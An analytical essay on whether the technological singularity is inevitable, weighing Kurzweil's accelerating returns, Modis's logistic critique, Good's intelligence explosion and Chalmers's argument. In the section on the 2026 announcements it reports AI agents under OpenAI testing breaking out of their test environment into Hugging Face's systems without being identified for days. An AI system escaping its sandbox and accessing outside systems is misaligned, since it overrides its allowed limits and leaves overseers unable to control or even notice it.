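# Is the Technological Singularity Inevitable? Runaway AI, Its Fusion with Society, and the Arguments For and Against

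## What the singularity means and what it would take for it to be inevitable

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives change too fast for people to predict or control. In the best-known version, engineers build an AI system that is better at engineering than they are, that system helps to produce a better one, and people soon cannot follow the changes. In other versions, people themselves become the superior intelligence by joining their minds to computers. Writers since the 1980s have argued that some form of singularity is inevitable, and in 2026 several leading figures in the AI industry announced that it had started. Critics reply that it may never happen, or that people could still choose to prevent it.

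Much of the disagreement is about what the words mean. "Singularity" has at least four common meanings, and "inevitable" can mean anything from "very likely" to "certain no matter what anyone does".

### Origins of the idea

The term goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam later recalled a conversation with him about how technology and ways of life were changing ever faster and seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. The remark does not mention thinking machines. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes it in *Technological Singularity* and adds that von Neumann apparently had ordinary progress in mind.

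The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion in 1965, when he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century, and he called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Such a machine is now usually called a superintelligence, an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. The process is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems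 do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research.

Good's argument has a gap. A machine that designs a better machine produces one improvement, but an explosion requires improvements to keep coming at least as quickly as before. In the famous passage, Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, without giving a reason why designing the tenth generation should be no harder than designing the second.

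Vinge turned the idea into a claim about fate. His 1983 magazine article was the first published statement that the singularity is inevitable, according to the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*. Vinge held at that time that the technical process leading to it "cannot yet be predicted" and was also "not important". Ten years later, in a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he did say how it might come about. He listed four routes:

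- computers "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks wake up together with their users, as one superhuman entity;
- the link between people and computers becomes so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Only the first of these is AI in the ordinary sense. Vinge classed the two routes that join people to computers and networks as intelligence amplification. He also wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because a fellow writer had teased AI enthusiasts for spending the past thirty years promising success in thirty years.

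### Four things people mean by it

Fisher and Severini cite a survey that counted nine overlapping theories of the singularity. Four meanings cause most of the confusion. Von Neumann described faster progress, and Good described an intelligence explosion. Vinge added a limit on prediction. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can test possibilities in their heads thousands of times faster, and he expected a superhuman intelligence to outpace people by a similar margin. He reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". The fourth meaning is a merger of people with machines, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects in the mid-2040s based on his law of accelerating returns.

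Any of these could happen without the others. Progress could speed up a great deal without any mind above the human level, though Vinge refused to call that a singularity and thought it would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". An intelligence explosion could take place inside data centres without anyone merging with a machine. A merger could go slowly enough for everyone to see it coming. Two of the meanings also conflict, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, pointed out in 2007. Kurzweil predicts that intelligence will spread out from Earth and reorganise matter throughout the universe for computation, and someone who can forecast that does not believe in a wall that blocks prediction. So evidence for a singularity in one sense, such as research speeding up, may not be evidence for a singularity in another.

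### Why exponential growth is not a singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no finite value, such as x = 0 for 1/x. Exponential growth has no such point. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years and about a million after twenty, but it is finite at every date.

Suppose instead that the doubling time keeps halving. The first doubling takes 12 months, the next 6, then 3, then 1.5, and so on. There are infinitely many doublings, but together they take only 24 months.

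| Months elapsed | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling times of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 … months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 24 | 4 | no finite value |

The values in the right-hand column lie on the curve x = 24/(24 − t), with t in months. Under exponential growth, a quantity rises by the same percentage every month (dx/dt = kx). On the right-hand column's curve, dx/dt = x²/24, so the percentage growth rate doubles whenever the quantity doubles.

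For a quantity to reach infinity in a finite time, its doubling times must keep shrinking, and fast enough that their sum is finite. Dividing twelve months by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on gives doubling times of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, which keep shrinking but have no finite sum, so the quantity never reaches infinity.

Nothing physical becomes infinite. A real process would run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments and leave the steep curve before month 24. An infinity in a model is best read as a sign that its assumptions fail before that date. A singularity in the social sense doesn't require an infinity either, since plain exponential growth could be too fast for parliaments and courts to keep up with. But exponential growth does not mathematically imply that there is a special date ahead. The American historian Henry Adams was an early example of someone who thought it did. Fisher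 and Severini describe how he started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which a fixed doubling rate cannot produce.

The same property explains why every generation can feel that it lives at the turning point. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, interviewed for Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, said that from any point on an exponential curve, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind. Every stretch has the same shape once rescaled, so people can't tell where they are on the curve from how steep it looks.

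### The announcements of 2026

Harsh Shivam's *AI singularity explained* lists the first claims in order. On 20 May, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity", and he treated the AI agents of the time as a dress rehearsal. Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July. In a podcast released three days later, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), took this to mean that AI can now improve itself. Altman had been more careful in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which Shivam quotes. There he wrote of a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and said that this was not the same as an AI system updating its own code autonomously. Asked whether the singularity had arrived, the computer scientist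 Stuart Russell said "No, and nor does Altman", as quoted in TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026). Russell noted that Altman's own forecasts put the necessary capabilities years away.

In August the payments company Stripe told its shareholders in a letter that the singularity had begun on 1 January. The company's leaders had seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the rate at which people start new firms. *The silicon god delusion*, published in the newsletter ftav, quotes the letter with some disbelief. The changes Stripe describes would be a singularity only in von Neumann's sense, if at all.

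The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of these executives, as far as he knew, had defined the term. He then tried several definitions himself. People have not merged with computers, and he saw no sign that anyone had lost the ability to look ahead. For Good's standard, he turned to a list he had once made of ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his count, current systems could do two at most, though he made that count in the summer, before companies announced their AI results in mathematics in the autumn. Marcus also argued that technology has not slipped out of human control, since "we can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to".

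Marcus's case is weakest on control. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marcus fairly answers that a person launched the test and that a physical firewall would have stopped the agents. But TechCentral points out that OpenAI did not identify its own agent until days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and an off switch is of little use to people who do not know they need it. Marcus also says that people keep the systems running mainly out of greed. That is a large concession on inevitability, because the singularity would still happen if people could stop it but never did.

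Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund on 17 October that "the singularity is here" (*Import AI 477*, 2026). He did define the term, as AI systems raising the pace of science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up, and he quoted Vinge in support. The quotation fits imperfectly, because Vinge attributes progress to greater-than-human intelligence, whereas Clark offered what he called the first signs that AI may be capable of science at the frontier. Musk went further on 22 November, declaring that superintelligence had arrived. Two days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk named no model and gave no evidence. The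 AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that this superintelligence still cannot drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in about twenty hours.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks people could be inside a singularity without noticing. In remarks that appear in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compares it to crossing the event horizon of a black hole, where the traveller cannot return but everything looks the same as before. This is a fair reply to people who expect a dramatic event, but it also means that the absence of one supports neither side, and that a claim to be past the horizon is very hard to check from within. Recursive self-improvement is a better subject for debate because people can look for it. A University of Sydney commentary on Altman's remark argues that it isn't happening, because the network inside a language model stays frozen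 after training. But a frozen model can still write the code for its successor, so this argument doesn't rule out recursive self-improvement.

### How strong a claim

Claims about the singularity can come in four strengths. The weakest is that the singularity is possible, meaning that no law of nature rules it out. The next is that it is probable. Conditional inevitability is the claim that if the singularity is technically possible, nobody will be able to prevent it. Unconditional inevitability is the claim that it will happen whatever people do.

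Fisher and Severini divide the debate in a similar way. Their "transformationalists" expect AI to remake society, which the "strong" ones consider certain and the "weak" ones consider likely. Kurzweil, who has called the singularity humanity's "destiny", is the clearest strong case. Bostrom is their example of a weak one. He set two conditions, that current trends in technology continue and that superintelligence proves feasible, and he thought both likely but neither guaranteed. Weak "skeptics", such as the forecaster Theodore Modis, accept that technology can be predicted very far ahead and expect the curves to flatten. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead, so they cannot consistently claim that the singularity will never come.

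Vinge's 1993 essay defends a conditional and fairly qualified form of inevitability, although Fisher and Severini place him among the strong transformationalists. He calls the singularity's coming inevitable at one point, but his central sentence is "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because he thought competition would defeat any ban. He also describes how it might fail to happen. Some researchers at a 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people assumed, in which case the computers of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. If so, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, and no machine would ever wake up. He also thought that people remain free to set the initial conditions.

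The source of the weak position's probabilities is also a problem. Bostrom relied on surveys of experts, most of whom expected human-level machine intelligence by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini object that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run, and that only 31 per cent of the people approached in the more recent survey answered. People who already take the idea seriously are more likely to respond, so the results may partly reflect the strong camp's existing confidence.

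### Three conditions

The singularity can happen only if three things are true. Greater-than-human intelligence must be feasible. Improvement must sustain itself, so that each advance leads to the next. And people must not stop it, whether by law, by agreement, by force or by losing interest.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the chance of feasibility is 0.9, the chance of self-sustaining improvement (given feasibility) is 0.6, and the chance that nobody stops it (given both) is 0.7. Then the chance of a singularity is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38, which is below one half even though each factor is above it. To reach 95 per cent overall with three equal factors, each has to be above 98 per cent. Conditional inevitability concerns only the last factor. Someone who put that factor at 99 per cent and kept the other two the same should still put the chance of a singularity at about 53 per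 cent.

Defenders of inevitability have two good replies. One is that a chain of this kind omits alternative routes. Vinge gave his several routes as a reason for confidence, and if four independent routes each had a 40 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 87 per cent. But his routes are not independent, because he says that three of the four depend on better computer hardware, so a single obstacle could block all three.

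The other reply is that "nobody stops it" is a different claim for 2030 than for all of history, because a ban has to hold every year. If a ban had a 5 per cent chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 92 per cent chance of breaking down within fifty years. This is probably the best argument for conditional inevitability, but it assumes a constant yearly risk, which could fall as inspection improves or rise as the technology gets cheaper. An inevitability claim without a date is also hard to refute, because a ban that has held so far could still fail later.

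The distinction between the two kinds of growth matters for self-sustaining improvement. Fisher and Severini describe three possible worlds. In stagnation, bottlenecks multiply faster than the innovations that would clear them. In a steady state, the two keep pace. In the singularity world, innovations outpace bottlenecks and each advance makes the next one easier. The scheme is useful, but they treat the singularity world as one of exponential growth, which covers both columns in the table. Their statement of what transformationalists must prove is similarly loose. They say even the weaker camp has to show that technology will keep improving exponentially, yet slower growth could also produce a machine that outperforms people. They are more convincing when they say that the strongest camp must be certain of every premise at once, and when they warn that belief in inevitability can help bring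 the singularity about, because rivals who think someone will build the technology anyway hurry to build it first.

The fusion thesis changes two of the three factors. It is the claim that AI and human society are becoming one system whose changes are self-reinforcing and irreversible. It has no standard text, and the name is a label for ideas found across Vinge, Kurzweil and later writers. If it is right, improvement can sustain itself through society rather than only inside a machine. Companies earn money with AI and spend it on more AI, while their customers and staff supply data and corrections. This also makes AI harder to stop, because a government that switched the systems off would shut down its own hospitals, banks and ministries too.

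The two effects can work in opposite directions, so fusion could leave a society unable to give up AI and yet less likely to reach a singularity. A loop that depends on people also depends on their budgets, elections and working hours, which are slow. In the made-up numbers, suppose fusion raises the chance that nobody stops the process from 0.7 to 0.95, but the slow human links cut the chance of self-sustaining improvement from 0.6 to 0.4. The product then falls from 0.38 to 0.34.

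## The argument from accelerating technological progress

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gave the argument its best-known form. Kurzweil thinks improvement has been sustaining itself since the first living cells, so he would put the chance that it sustains itself close to 1, rather than the 0.6 in the made-up numbers. If the argument is sound, we can expect the singularity without knowing which machine will bring it about or who will build it, because technology as a whole will get there whichever invention comes next.

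### How the law works

A single technology usually improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears a limit. Kurzweil calls such a technology a paradigm and accepts that every paradigm eventually reaches its limit. In 2001 he expected Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to end no later than 2019.

Under the law of accelerating returns, engineers look harder for a replacement as a paradigm nears its limits, and they have better tools than their predecessors had. The replacement then goes through its own S-curve, starting from the level that the old one reached. Kurzweil counted five paradigms in computing: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only the fifth. Kurzweil thought the sixth would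 be three-dimensional chips.

Kurzweil claims that these S-curves, joined end to end, give exponential growth or better. He plotted 49 calculators and computers by speed per $1,000 and found that the doubling time had shrunk from three years before 1950 to about one year by 2001. He explains this with a small model in which V is the computing power that a dollar buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Better knowledge gives better computers (V = aW), and better computers help people add to knowledge (dW/dt = bV), so knowledge grows exponentially (dW/dt = abW). If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. (The solution he prints contains an error and grows more slowly, but his equations do imply a double exponential.) Kurzweil acknowledges that even a double exponential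 has a finite value at every date. By the singularity, he means the stretch of the curve where growth looks vertical to the people living through it.

The model assumes that a given amount of computing power always adds the same amount to knowledge, but falling research productivity in chip-making casts doubt on this. Kurzweil's argument also requires each new paradigm to deliver about as much improvement as the last. If every paradigm brings ten doublings and they arrive at regular intervals, growth is exponential. If the first brings ten doublings and each later one brings half as many as the one before, the total never exceeds twenty doublings, or about a millionfold improvement, however many paradigms there are.

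### From computer chips to the history of the universe

Kurzweil thinks that any evolutionary process speeds up in this way, because each stage builds with the methods that the previous one produced. The first steps of life took billions of years, the big changes of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took only hundreds of thousands. Fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years, and by 2001, in his view, a paradigm shift took only a few years. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade and that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A steady doubling every decade gives about 15,000, but he thinks the doubling time is also shrinking.

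Fisher and Severini describe how his 2005 book goes back further still, to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, and treats the spread of order as the purpose of technological change. On this view, technology continues biology and the merger of people with machines is the next paradigm, so he can call the singularity destiny. He insists that the word only describes the outcome, which he expects because of the trend.

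Kurzweil's 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still has AI reaching the human level by 2029 and the singularity arriving by 2045, according to Sarosiek's critical review, *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* (2025). Sarosiek complains that Kurzweil doesn't properly explain his earlier failures and that the dates reflect "metaphysical conviction" more than data. The 2029 date looks much less eccentric now that the heads of AI companies say the singularity has already started, but it could prove right even if Kurzweil's theory is wrong. In 2001 he thought the most compelling route to intelligent software was to copy the brain's design, with tiny robots scanning it from the inside by 2030. The AI systems of 2026 came from training networks on huge amounts of text, although he did also expect computers to learn by reading the world's literature.

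### Exponential or logistic?

Theodore Modis, a physicist who became a forecaster, thinks that runaway growth is impossible. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that growth under competition is logistic. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply faster the more of them there are, but each new rabbit also leaves less grass for the others. So the speed of growth depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much room is left:

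dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M)

Here X is the number of rabbits, M is the largest number the field can feed, and α is the growth rate in a nearly empty field. While X is much smaller than M, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As X approaches M, growth stops.

Suppose three quantities start at about 1 and at first double every year. One grows exponentially and the other two grow logistically, with different ceilings.

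| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 128 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 942 | 16,120 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

In year 5 the exponential is 3 per cent above the lower logistic curve, and most real measurements are less accurate than that. By year 7 it is 13 per cent above, and by year 10 it is twice as high. The curve with the higher ceiling is hard to distinguish from an exponential for another ten years. The gap, as a share of the logistic value, equals the exponential value divided by the ceiling. Modis calculates that a 15 per cent gap, which he thinks anyone would notice, appears when growth has reached 13 per cent of the ceiling. Until then the ceiling could be at almost any level. The Alignment Forum's *Technological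 forecasting* describes this as a familiar problem in forecasting, even though researchers have found exponential-looking trends in many technologies besides computing.

Modis runs into the problem himself. The logistic curve he fitted to the world's population in the twentieth century levels off at under ten billion people. The one he fitted to the population since the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion, give or take up to 75 per cent.

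He tries to get around this with a rule of thumb. He reasons that a growth process can't seriously affect society before it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling, just as a seedling less than a tenth of the height of the full-grown tree is easy for a rabbit to eat. From this and three examples (American oil, transistor counts and world population), he concludes that once a technology is changing society, it can grow at most about 14 times larger. Computing is a clear counterexample. Airlines already relied on computers for bookings in the late 1960s, and Kurzweil estimates that computing improved several billionfold between then and 2012.

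In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil says he never denied that individual technologies follow S-curves. He accepts that computing also has an ultimate limit, but he calculates from physics that this limit is still trillions of times beyond present capacity. On this point they disagree only about when the curve will flatten, which Modis expects within decades and Kurzweil expects well after the singularity.

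They also disagree about the chain of S-curves. Modis thinks that a series of small S-curves forms a bigger one, which eventually flattens too. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. But the number of stable elements and the size of Italy limited that growth, and it isn't obvious that computing is near a comparable limit.

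Kurzweil has the opposite problem, because four successful shifts from one computing technology to the next don't guarantee a fifth. The evidence on the fifth is mixed. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter critical of Kurzweil, includes an interview with Tsu-Jae King Liu, who co-invented a leading transistor design. She says manufacturers are now stacking transistors in layers, much as Kurzweil predicted, but she doesn't expect the number per unit of volume to grow exponentially. She also says the cost per transistor has risen in the latest generations. Kurzweil could answer that he tracks calculations per dollar, which depend on chip design as well as on transistors.

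Kurzweil also dismisses most of Modis's other examples, such as US economic output and deaths from AIDS, because they aren't information technologies. This is a retreat from his 2001 claim that the law "applies to all of technology" and to any true evolutionary process, and Modis points out that Kurzweil's own book has a graph of US output. The narrower law is easier to defend, but it no longer covers the history of life and the universe, which is where the idea of destiny came from.

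### Choosing the milestones

For that longer history, Kurzweil relies on a chart of major events that come closer and closer together. Modis says the central version shows data he collected himself, and he acknowledges their weaknesses. He started with fifteen timelines of turning points, only twelve of them independent. One came without dates, so he added them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and one source was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online. He pooled 302 milestones, looked for clusters, and ended up with 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

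Next, he assumed that all 28 milestones were about equally important, and he defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change therefore equals a constant divided by the gap. The rising curve plots values calculated from the gaps, not measurements of change, so it depends on which events are on the list.

*Machines of Loving Grace* objects that the list reflects how people remember history. They know a lot about recent decades, less about recent centuries and very little about earlier ages. Someone who picks one event from 10 years ago, one from 100, one from 1,000 and one from 10,000 gets gaps of 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so events seem to speed up toward the present. A medieval monk who chose events the same way would have seen them speed up toward his own lifetime. The chapter adds that Kurzweil's biological milestones mostly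 lead up to humans, and that he leaves out gunpowder, Newtonian physics and the germ theory of disease, none of which fit the pattern. Modis raises the same worry about his own data. When someone told him he should have included Facebook, he wondered whether anyone would remember it in a thousand years.

In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil answers the charge that he chose convenient data points. He says the trends get clearer as he adds more machines, and asks whether anyone really believes that some device from 1901 gave better value than the computers of 2001. That is a good answer for computers, because anyone can look up their speed and price. It doesn't help with the milestones, because there is no agreed way to decide what counts as one. Kurzweil found the same pattern in fifteen people's lists of milestones, but all of them were looking back from the same period.

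The milestones also imply a date for the singularity. In Modis's exponential fit, each gap between milestones is about half as long as the one before, so the gaps add up to a finite time. The next milestones were due in 2009, 2015 and 2018. By 2022 a new one should have arrived every six days, and less than a year later the amount of change should have become infinite. So the milestone curve, unlike the computing curve, has a true singularity, and its date has passed. Modis thinks the date could be off by more than twenty years, so missing it does not yet rule out the exponential fit.

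Better evidence for long-run acceleration comes from economics. According to the essay *1960*, a Roman, a medieval Burgundian and a Victorian who extended the trend in economic growth would all have expected it to reach infinity in the early 21st century. Faulty memory can't easily explain why their dates agree, since it would lead each of them to place the singularity in their own time. Estimates of ancient output are rough, but the pattern is impressive. It held from the Stone Age until around 1960, then broke.

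### How the forecasts turned out

Henry Adams's extrapolation from coal is the earliest of these forecasts that people can now check. In 1904 he called the trend a law of acceleration, and he later extended it to thought, which he believed progressed as regularly as a body obeying the laws of motion. His deadline of 2025 has passed without infinite progress. Oil took over from coal around the middle of the twentieth century, as Kurzweil's law would lead one to expect, and progress still didn't become infinite, which weakens the possible defence that coal was only one paradigm.

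Hardware progress did not level off in the early 2000s, which Vinge had described as a sign that the singularity would not happen. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years until at least 2014, by which time it had grown about two millionfold since 1971. This rules out one way the singularity could have failed.

Kurzweil's record is uneven. He predicted in 1990 that a computer would beat the best human at chess by 2000, which happened in 1997. In 1999 he correctly predicted that military drones would be common by 2009. His forecasts about the body have been much less accurate. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to the human life span every year. That didn't happen, and in 2024 he predicted it for 2029, but only for people who are "diligent" about their health. In 2009 he said that by 2024, technology would be able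 to take him back to a biological age of forty. He rates his own accuracy at 86 per cent, though some independent estimates are much lower. The successes here depend mostly on better computers and the failures on biology, as one would expect if he has found a trend in computing and not a law of evolution.

Modis's forecasts have been no better. He had one clear success: a curve he fitted to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 levelled off at 2.3 per cent of all deaths, close to where the share did flatten in the mid-1990s. But he also announced that internet use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 per cent of the population, and that outside the US and the EU it would stop for the time being at 33 per cent. Well over 80 per cent of Americans now use the internet, as do more than half of people in the rest of the world. Modis had allowed for a new S-curve after a decade or so of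 slow growth, which may save his theory, but he criticises Kurzweil for the same move. He also expected transistor counts to rise less than eightfold after 2012. Liu says they are still doubling roughly every two years, and at that pace an eightfold rise takes six years.

Modis's logistic curve at first predicted milestones better than the exponential one. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis found no milestone at any of the three dates the exponential trend implied, whereas the logistic curve put the next one in about 2033. AI arrived before then. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counts it as a milestone on a par with the internet, in a shorter series that begins with fire, and expects the next one in about 2050. The slowdown he predicts has also moved later. His 2012 curve put the fastest change in the 1990s, yet Modis (2026) still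 writes that the rise in novelty "may soon begin slowing".

### From trend to necessity

A long, well-measured trend is a good reason to expect the next doubling but a much weaker reason to expect the next thirty, and it is no evidence that people couldn't stop the process if they tried. To show that progress is inevitable, Kurzweil needs something that forces the trend to continue, and he points to economic competition. At his speech-recognition company, each slightly more intelligent version outsold the last, and he couldn't give away versions that were two generations old. To stop progress, he wrote, "we would have to repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition".

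The inevitability he claims therefore depends on what companies and customers keep doing. Demand doesn't guarantee that research will succeed. People would pay a great deal to stop ageing, but Kurzweil's forecasts about ageing still failed.

Modis, by contrast, thinks society inevitably reins in runaway trends, without anyone deciding to. His main example is road deaths in the United States, which stayed at around 24 a year per 100,000 people for decades from the mid-1920s. Modis writes that if Ralph Nader hadn't campaigned for safer cars, someone else would have. But the death rate fell after 1980, which he has to explain by saying that people were flying instead, and a rate that stays flat for decades is no more a law than one that keeps doubling.

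Kurzweil's cosmic version of the law can at least be compared with what we see in the sky. He thinks that a species that invents computing will, within a few centuries, spread its intelligence outwards at close to the speed of light. If the galaxy had produced many such species, some would be far ahead of us and we should have noticed them. Searches have found nothing, so he concludes that humans must be the first. But the sky would look just as empty if technological species were common but their progress usually stalled, or if they destroyed themselves or chose to stop, and the singularity would then be far from inevitable.

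In a short comment on Modis's chapter, Vinge asked what level of computing and software would be enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach that level. These questions matter more than the shape of the curve. If the threshold in the table were 500, even the lower logistic curve would cross it in year 10, so Modis could be right about S-curves and still be wrong that the singularity "cannot happen". If the threshold were 5,000, the lower curve would never cross it, and nobody could have known this from the first five years of data. It is also unclear whether computing power is the right thing to plot, since Kurzweil himself says that enough hardware is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence.

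## The argument that self-improving AI leads to an intelligence explosion

Good's argument attributes runaway progress to machines taking over the work of designing machines. It doesn't rely on a trend in computing power, which can't show whether progress will reach the level that superhuman intelligence requires. If the argument is sound, improvement sustains itself once people have built a good enough machine, and a singularity will follow unless something stops it.

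### Good's argument in steps

Good made the argument in a few sentences. In separate steps, it runs as follows:

1. People will build a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design better machines than people can.
4. So it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.
5. That machine can do the same, and so can each of its successors.
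6. So machines will soon leave human intelligence far behind.

Good doesn't explain why a machine that designs better than people must be able to design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives a reason in *The Singularity*. People designed the machine, so their best design is at least as intelligent as it is. The machine is a better designer than people are, so its best design will be more intelligent than theirs, and therefore more intelligent than the machine itself. The same reasoning applies to each machine that follows.

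This proves that each machine can be more intelligent than its designer, but not how much more intelligent. Suppose that people score 100 on some scale of intelligence and the first machine scores 110. If each gain is half the size of the last, its successors score 115, 117.5, 118.75 and so on. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but none reaches 120. The first five steps could therefore all be true even if machines never became more than a fifth more intelligent than people.

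### Chalmers's version

Chalmers distinguishes three levels. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
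3. If there is AI+, there will be superintelligence soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his claim is much weaker than Good's or Kurzweil's. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters".

He gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. He measures intelligence only by behaviour, so the argument applies whether or not machines are conscious. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, but he put the chance of it arriving by 2100 at more than one half.

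The step to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that can itself be easily improved to make more intelligent ones. Human reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation alone isn't either, because a more accurate simulation only gets closer to the original brain. But programmers can improve almost any program, and Chalmers expected that if machine learning produced human-level AI, researchers would soon find a better learning algorithm.

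In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) asks why anyone should expect that. He writes that progress in learning algorithms has been neither quick nor easy, and that the algorithms often stop improving at a task however much researchers adjust them. But he also says the big advances of the time came largely from more data and larger networks. So researchers could extend the method without a better algorithm if somebody paid for the data and the computers.

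Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, whether people or machines, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstantial, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others are motivational, since people may not want to build such machines or a government may stop them. He deliberately leaves out other obstacles. If everything that could prevent superintelligence counted as a defeater, he would only have proved that it will come unless something prevents it, which is true of anything. Diminishing returns, for example, would make one of his premises false, so he doesn't count them as a defeater.

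Chalmers thinks the most likely defeater is a lack of motivation, including on the part of the machines, since an AI+ might work out that creating a more intelligent successor isn't in its own interests. A believer in inevitability could reply that one AI+ with a strong desire to create successors is enough. Chalmers accepts that this may be right if that system is the first AI+, but says that any others already in existence may be able to stop it. When he discussed a government ban with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States wouldn't attempt one, because a foreign power would then be more likely to create AI+ first.

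In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) agrees that unwillingness is the most likely defeater but doesn't think it very likely. He suspects that a singularity may already be unavoidable, and he cites the slow political response to climate change to show how hard it is to resist technology and markets. This political judgement needs its own evidence, because all three of Chalmers's premises could be true even if people decided not to build AI+.

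### The proportionality thesis

To rule out shrinking gains, and so close the gap in Good's argument, Chalmers assumes what he calls a proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. If the thesis is true, that machine can build one at least 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on. Generation n is then at least 1.1ⁿ times as intelligent as people. Chalmers contrasts this with a case where the gains shrink from 10 per cent to 5 and then to 2.5.

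| Generation | Every gain is 10 per cent | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (people) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.16 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 2.59 | 1.21 |
| 25 | 10.8 | 1.21 |
| 49 | 107 | 1.21 |

If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, steady gains reach it in 49 generations, while gains that halve each generation never reach it. It would be enough for the thesis to hold for one type of system over about a hundred generations.

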